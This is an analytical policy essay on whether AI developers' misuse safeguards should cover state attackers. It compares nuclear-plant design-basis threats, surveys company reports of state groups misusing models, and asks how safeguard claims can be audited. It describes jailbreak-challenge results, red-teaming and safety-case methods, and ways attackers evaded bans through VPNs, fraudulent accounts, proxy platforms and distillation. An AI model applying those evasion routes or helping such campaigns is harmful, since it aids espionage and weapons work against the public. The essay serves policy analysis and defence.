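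The point about intelligence is the most convincing of the four. The claim about companies is only partly right. A company can't impose sanctions or arrest a spy, but it already runs the classifiers, and it can refuse customers and close accounts without a mandate. The claim is more persuasive for theft, because the strongest security would probably need the state's help.

Even if all three premises were true, leaving state threats to governments would be safe only if governments dealt with them. The United States has long divided responsibility this way for nuclear power plants, so that case is a useful test of what such an arrangement requires.

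### Who defends a nuclear power plant?

In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, worried that Cuba might bomb them and wanted the company to show that they would be protected. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors at the time, refused to consider the question. In 1967 it made this practice a rule, 10 CFR 50.13, which is still in force. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) does not require a licence applicant to provide measures "for the specific purpose of protection" against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person".

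Siegel sued and lost. The ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), records the commission's three main reasons:

- Civilian companies could not realistically predict an enemy attack or design defences against it.
- The country had always relied on the military for this, so all citizens shared the burden.
- Much of the relevant information was secret, and public hearings were a bad place to discuss the rest.

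As the court understood it, the commission had decided that a duty to withstand foreign enemies would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The judges found nothing in the law against that decision.

An AI company could give very similar reasons today. But the court held only that a public regulator had the authority to draw this line. AI companies have so far mostly drawn it themselves, and they have an interest in where it falls.

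The exclusion also comes with a demanding duty to defend plants against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that their security must be able to defeat. After the attacks of September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, required plants to prepare for stronger attackers. Its *Design Basis Threat* (2007) requires plants to prepare for attackers who are willing to die, have help from insiders and enter in separate groups through several entrances. The attackers may also use cyberattacks and vehicle bombs, including bombs on boats.

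The commission defines these attackers by what they can do. It wrote that the rule does not focus on their "identity, sponsorship, or nationality", and that being beyond the design basis threat is not the same as being an enemy of the state. Guards don't have to work out whether Cuba sent the attackers. The plant's defences should stop any attack within the range the rule describes, so a small team of foreign saboteurs would in practice meet the same resistance as a terrorist cell.

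The upper limit is the largest attack that a private security force "can reasonably be expected to defend" against. Several commenters on the rule suspected that the real aim of this limit was to save money. The commission denied this, saying the law bars it from considering cost when it decides what level of protection is adequate. It pointed instead to legal limits on private guards, who can generally use only the weapons available to civilians.

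This reason doesn't carry over well to AI. A plant owner can't buy anti-aircraft missiles, but strong classifiers and isolated networks aren't reserved for the military. Privacy law may limit some monitoring, but otherwise AI companies are limited mostly by technology, staff and money. Google mentions "costs to innovation" when it explains why it stops short of higher security.

### What makes the nuclear division workable

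| | Nuclear power plants | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the attacker | A regulator, in a binding rule | Mostly the company, in its own policy |
| How detailed the description is | A public outline, with numbers and weapons in restricted documents | Usually a short phrase; Anthropic's 2025 list of thieves was more detailed |
| Who keeps it up to date | The regulator, which has reviewed threats with intelligence and police agencies since 1979 | The company, with whatever advice it gets |
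| Who checks the defence | The regulator approves each plant's security plan and tests it with mock attacks | The company, along with outside testers it agrees to work with |
| What happens if the attacker is stronger | Guards keep fighting while police and federal agencies respond | The company may ban users and warn others; the government's part is much less clear |

The first row matters most because it lets people other than the plant owners argue about the choice. The commission received 919 comments on the 2007 rule. Some people wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number who took part in the September 2001 hijackings. The commission had to respond publicly, and it rejected that argument while keeping its own number secret.

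If a regulator published the exact size and weapons of the assumed attacking force, terrorists would know how large and well armed a force they needed. The restricted documents avoid this by giving the details only to plant staff with the right clearance, while the public sees an outline. AI companies have the same problem and could reasonably keep their own details private too, but then someone outside the company would need to know them.

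The nuclear precedent gives only limited support for a clear division of responsibility between companies and the government. Commenters asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to say where the plant's responsibility ends and the government's begins, and it replied that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable". It preferred overlapping defences, with plans agreed in advance with the local police and a duty to report incidents so that federal agencies can respond. It also admitted that it has no power to order the military to protect a plant. The rule therefore limits what the owner must do, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will defend the plant against threats beyond that limit.

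At least for air attacks, somebody else had taken on the task of defence. When the commission proposed the rule in 2005, it thought the best protection against a hijacked plane was better security at airports and on airlines. Many people disagreed, but they could check whether airport security had improved. An AI company that leaves defence against states to the government should be able to point to similar protection that outsiders can check.

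Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, challenged the 2007 rule in court, arguing that the design basis threat should not depend on what private guards can reasonably be expected to defend against. This objection is serious because an attack too strong for the guards would still endanger people living near the reactor. It also applies to an AI company that plans only for attackers its present safeguards can handle.

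The division is also under pressure from efforts to reduce the burden on industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed replacing many detailed rules with more flexible ones. Plants would still have to protect against the design basis threat, but with "reasonable assurance" instead of "high assurance", terms the commission considers equivalent in practice. The commission expects the whole package, which also covers drug testing and other matters, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all for the industry.

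The current rules require at least ten armed responders at each site. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the proposed changes would let owners dismiss their armed guards and rely entirely on the local police. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, warns that police officers have other priorities, might arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. If he is right, handing the job to the police would leave the plant less safe even if they accepted it.

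RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, looking for lessons for AI companies. It found that oversight bodies set up these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. Anyone who cites the nuclear exclusion as a model for AI should therefore also accept a regulator for AI.

### Only the developer sees the conversation

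The government can't defend against a state's misuse of an AI model in the way it might defend a reactor. An attack on a reactor happens at a known place, where soldiers can see it. A state that misuses a model may only be typing questions into an ordinary account, and the government doesn't normally see those questions.

Suppose a state laboratory buys access to a model through a trading company in another country. An intelligence agency may know that the company is a front, but not what it is asking the model. The developer can see the questions, and only the developer can close the account, but it thinks the customer is a small biotechnology firm.

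OpenAI bases its plans for cyber defence on this kind of cooperation. In its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, the company says it checks possible misuse against trusted intelligence sources to find threat actors and compromised accounts. It wants governments to share more about attackers' tools, targets and ways of evading safeguards, so it can detect misuse earlier. It also wants AI companies to share signs of abuse with each other, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, because "no single lab will have the full picture".

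In its plan, OpenAI mentions state-backed cyber activity among the growing dangers but never asks the government to take over the defence against such attackers. It calls preventing unauthorised access to its models and weights one of its most important safety controls. The plan covers only cybersecurity, but the reasoning applies at least as well to biology, where conversations with a model may be the only early sign of a weapons program.

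Sharing is risky because most people whose conversations look suspicious will be innocent, and a company that passes too much to intelligence agencies could lose its users' trust. These risks are a reason to set clear rules about what companies report, but they don't make the government any better able to act without the companies' help.

### Proxies, allies and the user's own government

States often work through other people. A government might hire a criminal gang, tolerate it in return for favours, or place a scientist at a private firm. If a developer's duty ended where state involvement began, whether it had to guard against a gang would depend on a payment it probably couldn't discover. It would also have the least responsibility to guard against some of the most dangerous gangs.

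The nuclear regulator avoids most of this difficulty by ignoring who sponsors an attacker. An AI company could do the same by applying something like RAND's five classes to misuse of its product as well as to theft, regardless of who the attacker works for.

It is also unclear which government should be responsible. A nuclear plant is in one country, and that country's army can defend it, but an AI product has users all over the world. American agencies have good reason to look for Russian or Chinese misuse of an American model. They may be less interested in what an ally does with it, and they are a poor check on misuse by their own government.

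AI companies are also increasingly supplying governments. OpenAI plans to expand access to its more capable and permissive cyber models for federal, state and local defenders, and later for allied countries. It says it will tighten vetting and monitoring as the models become more powerful. These users have good reasons to want the models, but if the company left all state threats to the government, an official who misused a model would be hard to stop, because the government is also that official's employer. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says government involvement is probably necessary to protect weights, but warns that it "carries its own risks".

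Anthropic's industry recommendations handle state threats better than a simple exclusion of states would. Their provisions on users backed by "top-tier states" make no exception for friendly states. The exemption for members of a credible safety regime applies only to theft of weights, so a government that joined such a regime could still count as a possible misuser of the product.

### What governments have taken on so far

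Governments already do some of this work, most visibly by testing models. The UK AI Security Institute looked for jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent before its release, and in August 2024 its American counterpart signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI says it also uses feedback from the US government, the European Commission and other agencies, where appropriate, when it assesses risks. These arrangements help companies find weaknesses, but the companies still run the safeguards and decide what to fix.

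Nuclear weapons are the best example of a threat on which the government supplies expertise that a company can't get elsewhere. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, that is meant to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency, which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, contributed the expertise, and Anthropic applied the classifier to its own traffic. Dividing the work this way is sensible, and it is almost the opposite of leaving state threats to the government.

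The government's share of responsibility for other dangers is less settled. In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security described the government as "playing catch-up" on AI expertise. It said companies' voluntary promises to share information with the federal government already faced hurdles and would probably become inadequate as the drawbacks of transparency grew. Earlier that year, *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) suggested that it might be prudent for states to build the capacity to track threats from AI systems and carry out countermeasures.

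The White House seems to agree that this capacity needs work. In March 2026 it published a policy framework urging Congress to ensure that national security agencies can understand frontier AI risks and plan for them, partly by working with the companies, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Federal Government Should Partner with Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (2026). The center wants agencies and companies to go further and build shared environments for testing models against realistic cyberattacks.

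Companies are also asking the government to do more. In its April plan, OpenAI proposed a government-led "real-time coordination hub" where AI companies, cloud providers and others could share threat information and respond faster. It also wanted to agree with governments on a threat model to guide decisions about access, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI is unlikely to have already handed responsibility for some attackers to the government if the two still need to agree on who the attackers are.

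OpenAI and Anthropic backed an open letter on cyber defence in August. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that the letter asked governments to coordinate communication with industry about possible threats. It also asked AI companies to provide the defenders of critical infrastructure with access to AI, training and money.

Help with protecting weights is at a similar stage. The Cipher Brief commentary calls on the US government to work with developers on securing their internal models, and the most detailed plan for stopping top state thieves comes from a nonprofit task force. Intelligence agencies may well warn companies privately about particular spies or attacks. But the public can't learn from a private warning which attacks the government has agreed to stop, or what happens if it fails.

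A diplomatic agreement between the United States and China might discourage both from stealing or misusing each other's models, if each could verify that the other was complying. Without such checks, a developer would have little reason to relax its safeguards. Anthropic's recommendations name no existing regime credible enough for its exemption to apply.

Governments are useful partners, but no agency appears to have publicly accepted responsibility for the state attackers that a developer leaves out of its safeguards against misuse of a commercial model. The case for relying on the government is better for theft, though most of the help that the strongest security needs has only been proposed. A company that wants to hand over part of the job could name the agency, agree with it on the level of attack at which responsibility shifts, and promise to report suspected state activity within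 a fixed time. Until an agency accepts those terms, only the developer can block a state attacker's conversation with the model.

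## If states are outside the frameworks, why do the companies report on stopping them?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google block some state attackers. Each company looks for hackers, propagandists and other abusers among its users, closes their accounts and publishes reports on the most notable cases.

A company may promise no protection against states in its framework and still ban state users and publicise the bans. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic activated safeguards aimed at non-state attackers. Six months later it announced that it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude.

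A company can try to stop an attacker without promising to succeed, so reporting on states is consistent with leaving them outside the framework. But people who read only the threat reports may think the company has promised to keep states out, and people who read only the framework may think the company ignores them.

### What the companies found

The best-known case appears in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group relied mostly on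 ordinary open-source hacking tools, so Claude mainly supplied labour. It also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers many more cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group used AI to test its malware against security products and rebuild whatever they detected.

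OpenAI announced its most prominent bans on 8 October 2026. Johnson reported that a Russian group had secretly controlled a research centre in Latin America (*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, 2026). The centre's local staff apparently did not know who they were working for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russians seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

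Google reported in November 2025 that state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China were trying to use AI for tasks ranging from reconnaissance to data theft (Google, 2025). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) gives more recent examples.

The table shows the main cases. Anthropic and OpenAI both rate the reach of influence operations on a scale from 1 to 6.

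| Report | State alleged | Use of the model | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | China | Most of the work in an espionage campaign | A handful of successful break-ins |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Russia | Phishing, malware and sorting of stolen data, mainly against Ukrainian and European targets | Theft of more than 300,000 identity records from a North African agency, and of email from at least eight organisations |
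| Anthropic, September 2026 | Russia | Scripts, staff contracts and forged documents for a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio broadcasts; reach of 4 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Iran | Campaign plans and propaganda for three state-aligned institutions | Posts on several platforms; reach of 3 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | China | Software for choosing air-defence targets, with 12 sites in Taiwan as the default scenario | 12 versions of the software |
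| Johnson, October 2026 | Russia | Reports to superiors and faked leaks for a campaign in Latin America | Fact-checks and official denials; reach of 5 |
| Johnson, October 2026 | Iran | Articles under the names of at least seven invented journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, with few reactions; reach of 4 |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | North Korea | Thousands of prompts to analyse known software flaws and check attack code | A larger stock of working attacks |
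| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | China | Software to manage a network that probably hides where attacks come from | Faster development |

The companies made these attributions themselves, and some are firmer than others. OpenAI did not link the Russian operation to a particular agency, and it thought the Iranian one resembled the work of a commercial contractor. Anthropic concluded that a team in Russia building software for armed drone swarms consisted of freelancers, although they claimed to have government funding.

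Anthropic noticed the Chinese espionage campaign because the activity went on for so long. It found the operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators, and a blocked request led it to a network serving virologists. Google says it disables the accounts of malicious Gemini users.

### Do the frameworks simply cover bigger harms?

One way to reconcile the bans with the frameworks is that the frameworks deal only with catastrophes. A false article in a small news outlet is far below that scale.

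OpenAI made this kind of division explicitly in April 2025, when it took persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through three other means:

- its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave
- limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying
- investigations into misuse, including influence operations

The October 2026 bans are an example of the third. OpenAI limited the framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It did not say which criteria persuasion failed, but the last seems most likely. Influence campaigns usually work slowly, and a government can publicly correct a false story, as Bolivia's did after the Russian group used a fake recording to spread the claim that the authorities were about to cut off water to La Paz.

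The division between the frameworks and the threat reports isn't permanent, since harmful manipulation has returned as a risk category in the document OpenAI wrote to comply with the law. It depends on the type of harm, not on who the attacker is. Anthropic banned a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites for paying clients, just as it banned Russian and Iranian propagandists. So the division explains why influence operations are common in the threat reports and rare in the frameworks, but not why a company would leave out states when the harm could be catastrophic.

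In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better, and planned to do the work at a military research institute. Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic does not say that either group meant any harm, and the work could help with vaccines or early warning. But a flu virus engineered to spread between people is the sort of danger the frameworks exist to prevent, so the size of the possible harm can't be the reason for treating these users as outside the frameworks.

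### A promise needs more evidence than a ban

A better explanation is that a company needs more confidence to say its safeguards will stop a certain attacker than to ban an account. The claim requires tests showing that the safeguards will probably work against that attacker, while a ban requires only evidence about the account. Anthropic can truthfully say that it disrupted a Chinese espionage campaign without knowing how many similar campaigns it missed.

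This is the most convincing of the four explanations, and it fits how the companies describe their work. Anthropic expects "persistent threats" from well-motivated attackers, some state-sponsored, and promises to keep working against them, but it never says it will catch them all.

The explanation justifies offering no guarantee, but it doesn't justify making no commitment at all. Anthropic, for example, needed ten days to map the Chinese campaign, and it could commit to investigating suspected state activity within a set time. As long as this work remains outside the framework, the company could cut the team that does it without breaking any of the framework's commitments.

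The published cases can't replace a test of the safeguards either. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. A company that reports 10 state operations in a year may have caught 10 out of 12 or 10 out of 500.

### Do bans come too late?

A third explanation is that framework safeguards are supposed to prevent harm, while a ban comes after misuse and can at best prevent more of it. The espionage cases fit this well. The Chinese group had already broken into several organisations by the time Anthropic banned its accounts, and the Russian group had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of data.

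Influence operations fit less well because they take time to build. Anthropic often sees the plans and drafts before anything reaches social media, and it disrupted several operations before they had an audience. Ordinary safeguards sometimes prevent this misuse too. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT would not help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations.

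The frameworks also rely on bans because the companies expect a biological weapons project to take long enough for them to notice the user and interrupt the work. A lasting ban can therefore help stop such a project.

The chikungunya case casts doubt on whether a company can keep a well-connected user out for long. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and other models. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the network. The operator was back within days and then had the platform send sensitive biology questions to other companies' models. Claude later gave editorial help with the results of the same research.

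The classifier, which Anthropic designed with novices in mind, had stopped the original request, but the ban on this operator barely slowed him down. Although a lone novice might give up after losing an account, a research program with a paid intermediary can buy another. A company that relies on bans to interrupt a long weapons project should therefore test whether they work against such an intermediary.

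### Theft of the weights and ordinary use

The last explanation is that the frameworks exclude states only when it comes to theft of the model weights, whereas nearly all the threat reports are about people using the product. On this reading, the security standard doesn't cover a state hacker who breaks into Anthropic's servers, but the deployment safeguards may still need to stop one who types a question into Claude.

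This fits the wording of Anthropic's 2025 policy, which listed the excluded groups only in its security rules. It also fits what Google had seen by early 2026. TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* quotes Google as saying it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by "advanced persistent threat" groups, although such groups were using Gemini. Most of these groups are state-backed. This doesn't show that Google's weights are safe, because Google might not notice a careful theft.

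The reading is less convincing for deployment safeguards in practice, because Anthropic aimed its biology classifier at novices. Two state-supported toxin projects went "largely unimpeded". Anthropic says this was by design, because the same research could produce medicines. The classifier does not exclude states as users, but Anthropic did not build it to stop the kind of work state scientists are likely to do.

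Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, also blurs the line between theft and ordinary use. Anthropic says that Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to train its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group. Alibaba is a company, but a state could use the same method. The resulting imitation would be worth less than the model's weights, but the state could run it without Anthropic's safeguards. A company whose policy covers states as users but not as thieves would have to decide whether distillation counts as use or theft.

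### Which adversary do country bans assume?

Anthropic also restricts access by country. It has banned users in China and Russia for breaking its Supported Regions Policy, which sets out where people may use its products, and it blocks access from Iran.

The frameworks distinguish attackers by skill or funding, but this policy excludes people by country, so it treats a chemistry student in Tehran and an Iranian intelligence officer alike. It doesn't apply to a novice terrorist in Ohio, the kind of attacker Anthropic's weapons safeguards are mainly meant to stop, or to a weapons scientist working for a government in a supported country.

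Some of the users Anthropic looks for belong to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". In 30 days of activity linked to such institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. So Anthropic treats certain states as adversaries when it decides who may use Claude, even though the safeguards it has promised for its weapons thresholds target non-state attackers.

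With a country ban, the company doesn't have to prove what a user intended. Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions, even though the classifier had let most of their work through. But a ban also shuts out many harmless people, and those who obey it are probably the least dangerous.

A state can get around such a ban fairly easily. The Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes accounts that were promoting a self-described expert community in Israel. OpenAI banned them in August 2026 and traced the operation to Russia. Those users also used VPNs, according to *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A country ban therefore makes access less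 convenient for a state and gives the company a reason to close the account, but it is a weak barrier against anyone with funding.

A restriction based on ownership can cover a foreign company's subsidiary in a permitted country, which a restriction based on location would miss. But an ownership restriction works only if the provider knows who the customer is. Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, reached Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. An ownership rule would stop Moonshot from openly signing a contract through a Singapore office, but it would do little to stop thousands of accounts opened under false names.

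### How much do states gain, and how many go unnoticed?

The cases show that states do use public AI products. It is less clear how much states gain from them, which was the basis of Anthropic's 2025 exclusion. Google found that AI had produced no "breakthrough capabilities" for influence operations. Anthropic thought the bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help, partly because the classifiers on its better models had limited him to weak ones. The gain was much larger in espionage, where AI did work that would otherwise have needed a team.

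As its models have improved, Anthropic has become less confident that they give sophisticated biologists little help. It now restricts a wide range of biology questions on Claude Fable 5, and it concluded in September 2026 that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programs for trusted users. So in practice, Anthropic is already trying to stop people with more training than the novices in its original plan.

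The cases also make it harder to distinguish states from other actors. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to look for unknown flaws in network equipment, and one of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. In 2025 Anthropic associated the ability to build attacks from such flaws with states and about ten other groups. It now says the main difference between state and criminal hackers is what they want, because AI has given both access to the same advanced abilities.

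Nobody outside the companies can tell how much state use goes unnoticed, and the companies probably can't either. The people they catch may be unusually careless. The Iranian propagandists repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were, and Anthropic notes that more sophisticated users can make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. Some of the services that researchers used to reach Claude did not retain their conversations, so investigators have little to examine.

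Careful attackers may also choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. The researcher who built the air-defence software ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude, and Anthropic could see only the part of the work done with Claude.

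A state may use Claude without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers. One customer, who probably had ties to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage and asked whether the person being followed was behaving abnormally. He thought he was using Moonshot's own model, and Anthropic discovered him only while investigating Moonshot.

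Anthropic's September report describes no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. This could mean that the stronger safeguards and restricted access are working, or that the people who misuse those models are better at hiding it.

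## Can an outsider check a safeguard claim when the attacker is loosely defined?

An outsider could check what a company claims about its safeguards, even though threat reports can't establish how well those safeguards work. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, required tests showing that "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. But two auditors could read the same test results and disagree about whether Anthropic had met this requirement if one pictured an amateur and the other pictured a team of professionals.

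### What the labels leave out

To imitate an attacker, a tester needs to know the attacker's skill, money, number of people, time and access to the model. RAND's categories of thieves cover all five, but the labels AI companies use for people who misuse models mostly cover one or two.

| Label | Skill | Money | People | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Novice" (OpenAI) | A basic relevant technical background | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
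| "Basic technical backgrounds" (Anthropic) | For example, an undergraduate science degree | Not given | Individuals or groups | Not given | Not given |
| "Low to medium resourced" (Google) | Not given | No figure | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| "Small organizations" (OpenAI, for cyberattacks) | Not given | Not given | No figure | Not given | Not given |
| "Realistic access levels and resources" (Anthropic, 2025) | Not given | No figure | Not given | Not given | No details |
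| "Well-resourced team" (Anthropic, 2026) | Support from recent PhDs | Millions of dollars | No figure | Not given | Not given |

Skill labels are the easiest to test because a company can recruit people who fit them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they hired people with science backgrounds but no biology training. But these labels don't specify the attacker's money or time. A chemistry graduate counts as a "novice" whether they have $500 and a free weekend or $500,000 and a year off work.

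Anthropic comes closest to a usable description in the footnote to its current policy that mentions millions of dollars and recent PhDs. But the footnote doesn't give the team's size or how long the team has, and "millions" could mean $2 million or $90 million. It also describes who would benefit from a jailbreak rather than who would carry it out.

### One test result, several verdicts

In Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak challenge, only four of the 339 people who got past the first question got past all eight. Anthropic listed the results, along with tests of the classifiers it was about to release, as its evidence on the "realistic access levels and resources" requirement. What an outsider can conclude from the challenge depends heavily on the missing details about the attacker.

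The table applies four readings of "realistic" to the challenge results, assuming that the released classifiers were exactly as hard to beat as the ones in the challenge. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as having a budget of less than $30,000, and the table uses that upper limit.

| "Realistic" attacker | What the challenge implies | Verdict |
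|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist with 16 free hours | Nobody succeeded in under 33 hours | Pass |
| One skilled person with months to spare | About 1 contestant in 85 succeeded | Pass, if 1 in 85 counts as "highly unlikely" |
| A novice with almost $30,000 | The novice could match Anthropic's top bounty of $26,000 | Fail, if one of the winners would sell |
| 100 skilled people working separately | About a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds | Fail |

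The 70 percent figure assumes that each person has the same chance as a contestant, independently of the others. A real team would share what it learned and might do better.

Other words in the requirement, such as "greatly", also depend on the attacker. Anthropic only had to prevent help that greatly increased an attacker's abilities, so the quality of the jailbroken answers matters. Graders gave points for useful details. On the fifth question, where the pass mark was 5, jailbroken answers averaged 5.1 points and answers from a model without safeguards averaged 8.6. On the second question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than those from the model without safeguards.

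Anthropic noted that contestants moved on as soon as they passed, which probably explains much of the difference. A person with a weekend might also stop at a passing answer, but a team with six months would keep improving it.

Anthropic didn't claim that its safeguards would stop 100 specialists, and it had good reasons to concentrate on novices. But it is hard for an auditor to find out how strong a jailbreaker Anthropic had in mind. Its report describes the beneficiary fairly well, but the entry for the policy's threat modeling requirement reads "Details of our threat models are internal only."

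### How to turn an attacker into a test

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers start by stating what their safeguards must achieve, including the threat actors they considered and the assumptions they made. Developers then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is enough. If the opening statement doesn't specify the attacker, nobody can judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

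The American guidance goes into more detail about the attacker. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to write "threat profiles" that specify the harmful task, who might attempt it, how they would use the model and how harm would follow. The institute treats a criminal group and a state as separate profiles, even if both use the same ability to find software flaws. OpenAI's main cyber thresholds name no actor, so they don't make this distinction.

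For chemical and biological weapons, the institute separates states from non-state actors and suggests three non-state profiles: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. Developers can rate each profile on scientific expertise, available time, ability to get materials, and ability to use AI models, including getting around safeguards. Rating jailbreaking skill separately from scientific expertise helps because the two need different tests.

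The profile then determines who should test the safeguards by attacking them. The institute recommends comparing the testers' expertise, resources and time with the attacker's, and making up for any shortfall. If the attacker is a team with a year to spend and the testers have only a month, the developer could tell the testers more about the safeguards or split a hard task into easier parts. The institute also wants a record of who the testers were and what time, resources and access they had, which would let an outsider check whether the comparison was fair. It admits that companies may be unable to imitate some attackers accurately, and that imitating them can be dangerous or unethical.

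### From a test to an estimate of harm

Clymer and colleagues go furthest in connecting the attacker to a number, in a safety case they wrote for an imaginary developer. They define a novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience, and they count an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

The developer designs the test around these assumptions. It hires testers who are better at jailbreaking than novices and gives them at least the resources a novice would have, including a cash budget and access to black markets. Testers earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the developer, so they have no financial reason to go easy on it. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the main results.

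The tests show how long an attacker must spend evading the safeguards to get a given number of answers. Call this time E(r) for r answers. An attacker who can use Q answers a day would need r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker's chance of success is the same at the end of either period, so the safeguards only slow him down. They then calculate:

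expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per successful attempt × average chance of success

The average accounts for how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer subtracts the harm it would expect if the model didn't exist, and the remainder is the model's uplift.

Suppose a weapons project has a 10 percent chance of success after 60 days with an unguarded model, and no chance if the attacker stops sooner. Safeguards raise the time needed to 100 days. If 30 percent of novices would keep going for 60 days but only 5 percent for 100, their average chance of success falls from 3 percent to 0.5 percent. State teams are paid and seldom give up. If 90 percent of them would last 60 days and 85 percent would last 100, their average falls only from 9 percent to 8.5 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a safeguard that works well against novices may do little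 against a state, even if both need the same time to jailbreak the model.

The safety case also requires the developer to defend its choice of attacker. One of its main claims is that the model can't push the risk above the acceptable level except by helping novices, and the developer has to support this with expert assessments of the model's abilities. An auditor could therefore directly challenge the developer's decision to exclude states. The claim would be hard to defend for a model like Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could significantly help well-resourced actors if it had no safeguards.

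A company could also use a different kind of argument for each attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes safety cases based on a model's lack of ability from those based on protective measures. A company might argue that its model can't help a state much and that its safeguards stop novices, if it gives evidence for both claims.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and experts have to estimate how many people will attempt misuse and how long they will persist. The method works poorly when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one possible approach among several. Even so, an auditor who doubts the result can see which assumption to dispute.

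An auditable claim could be short. A company might write, "A person with no biology training, $30,000, three months and ordinary paid accounts will get complete answers to fewer than 5 of our 50 test questions." Outsiders could argue that $30,000 is too low, or hire testers to check the claim. They could do neither if the company described the attacker only as "realistic".

### How the frameworks score

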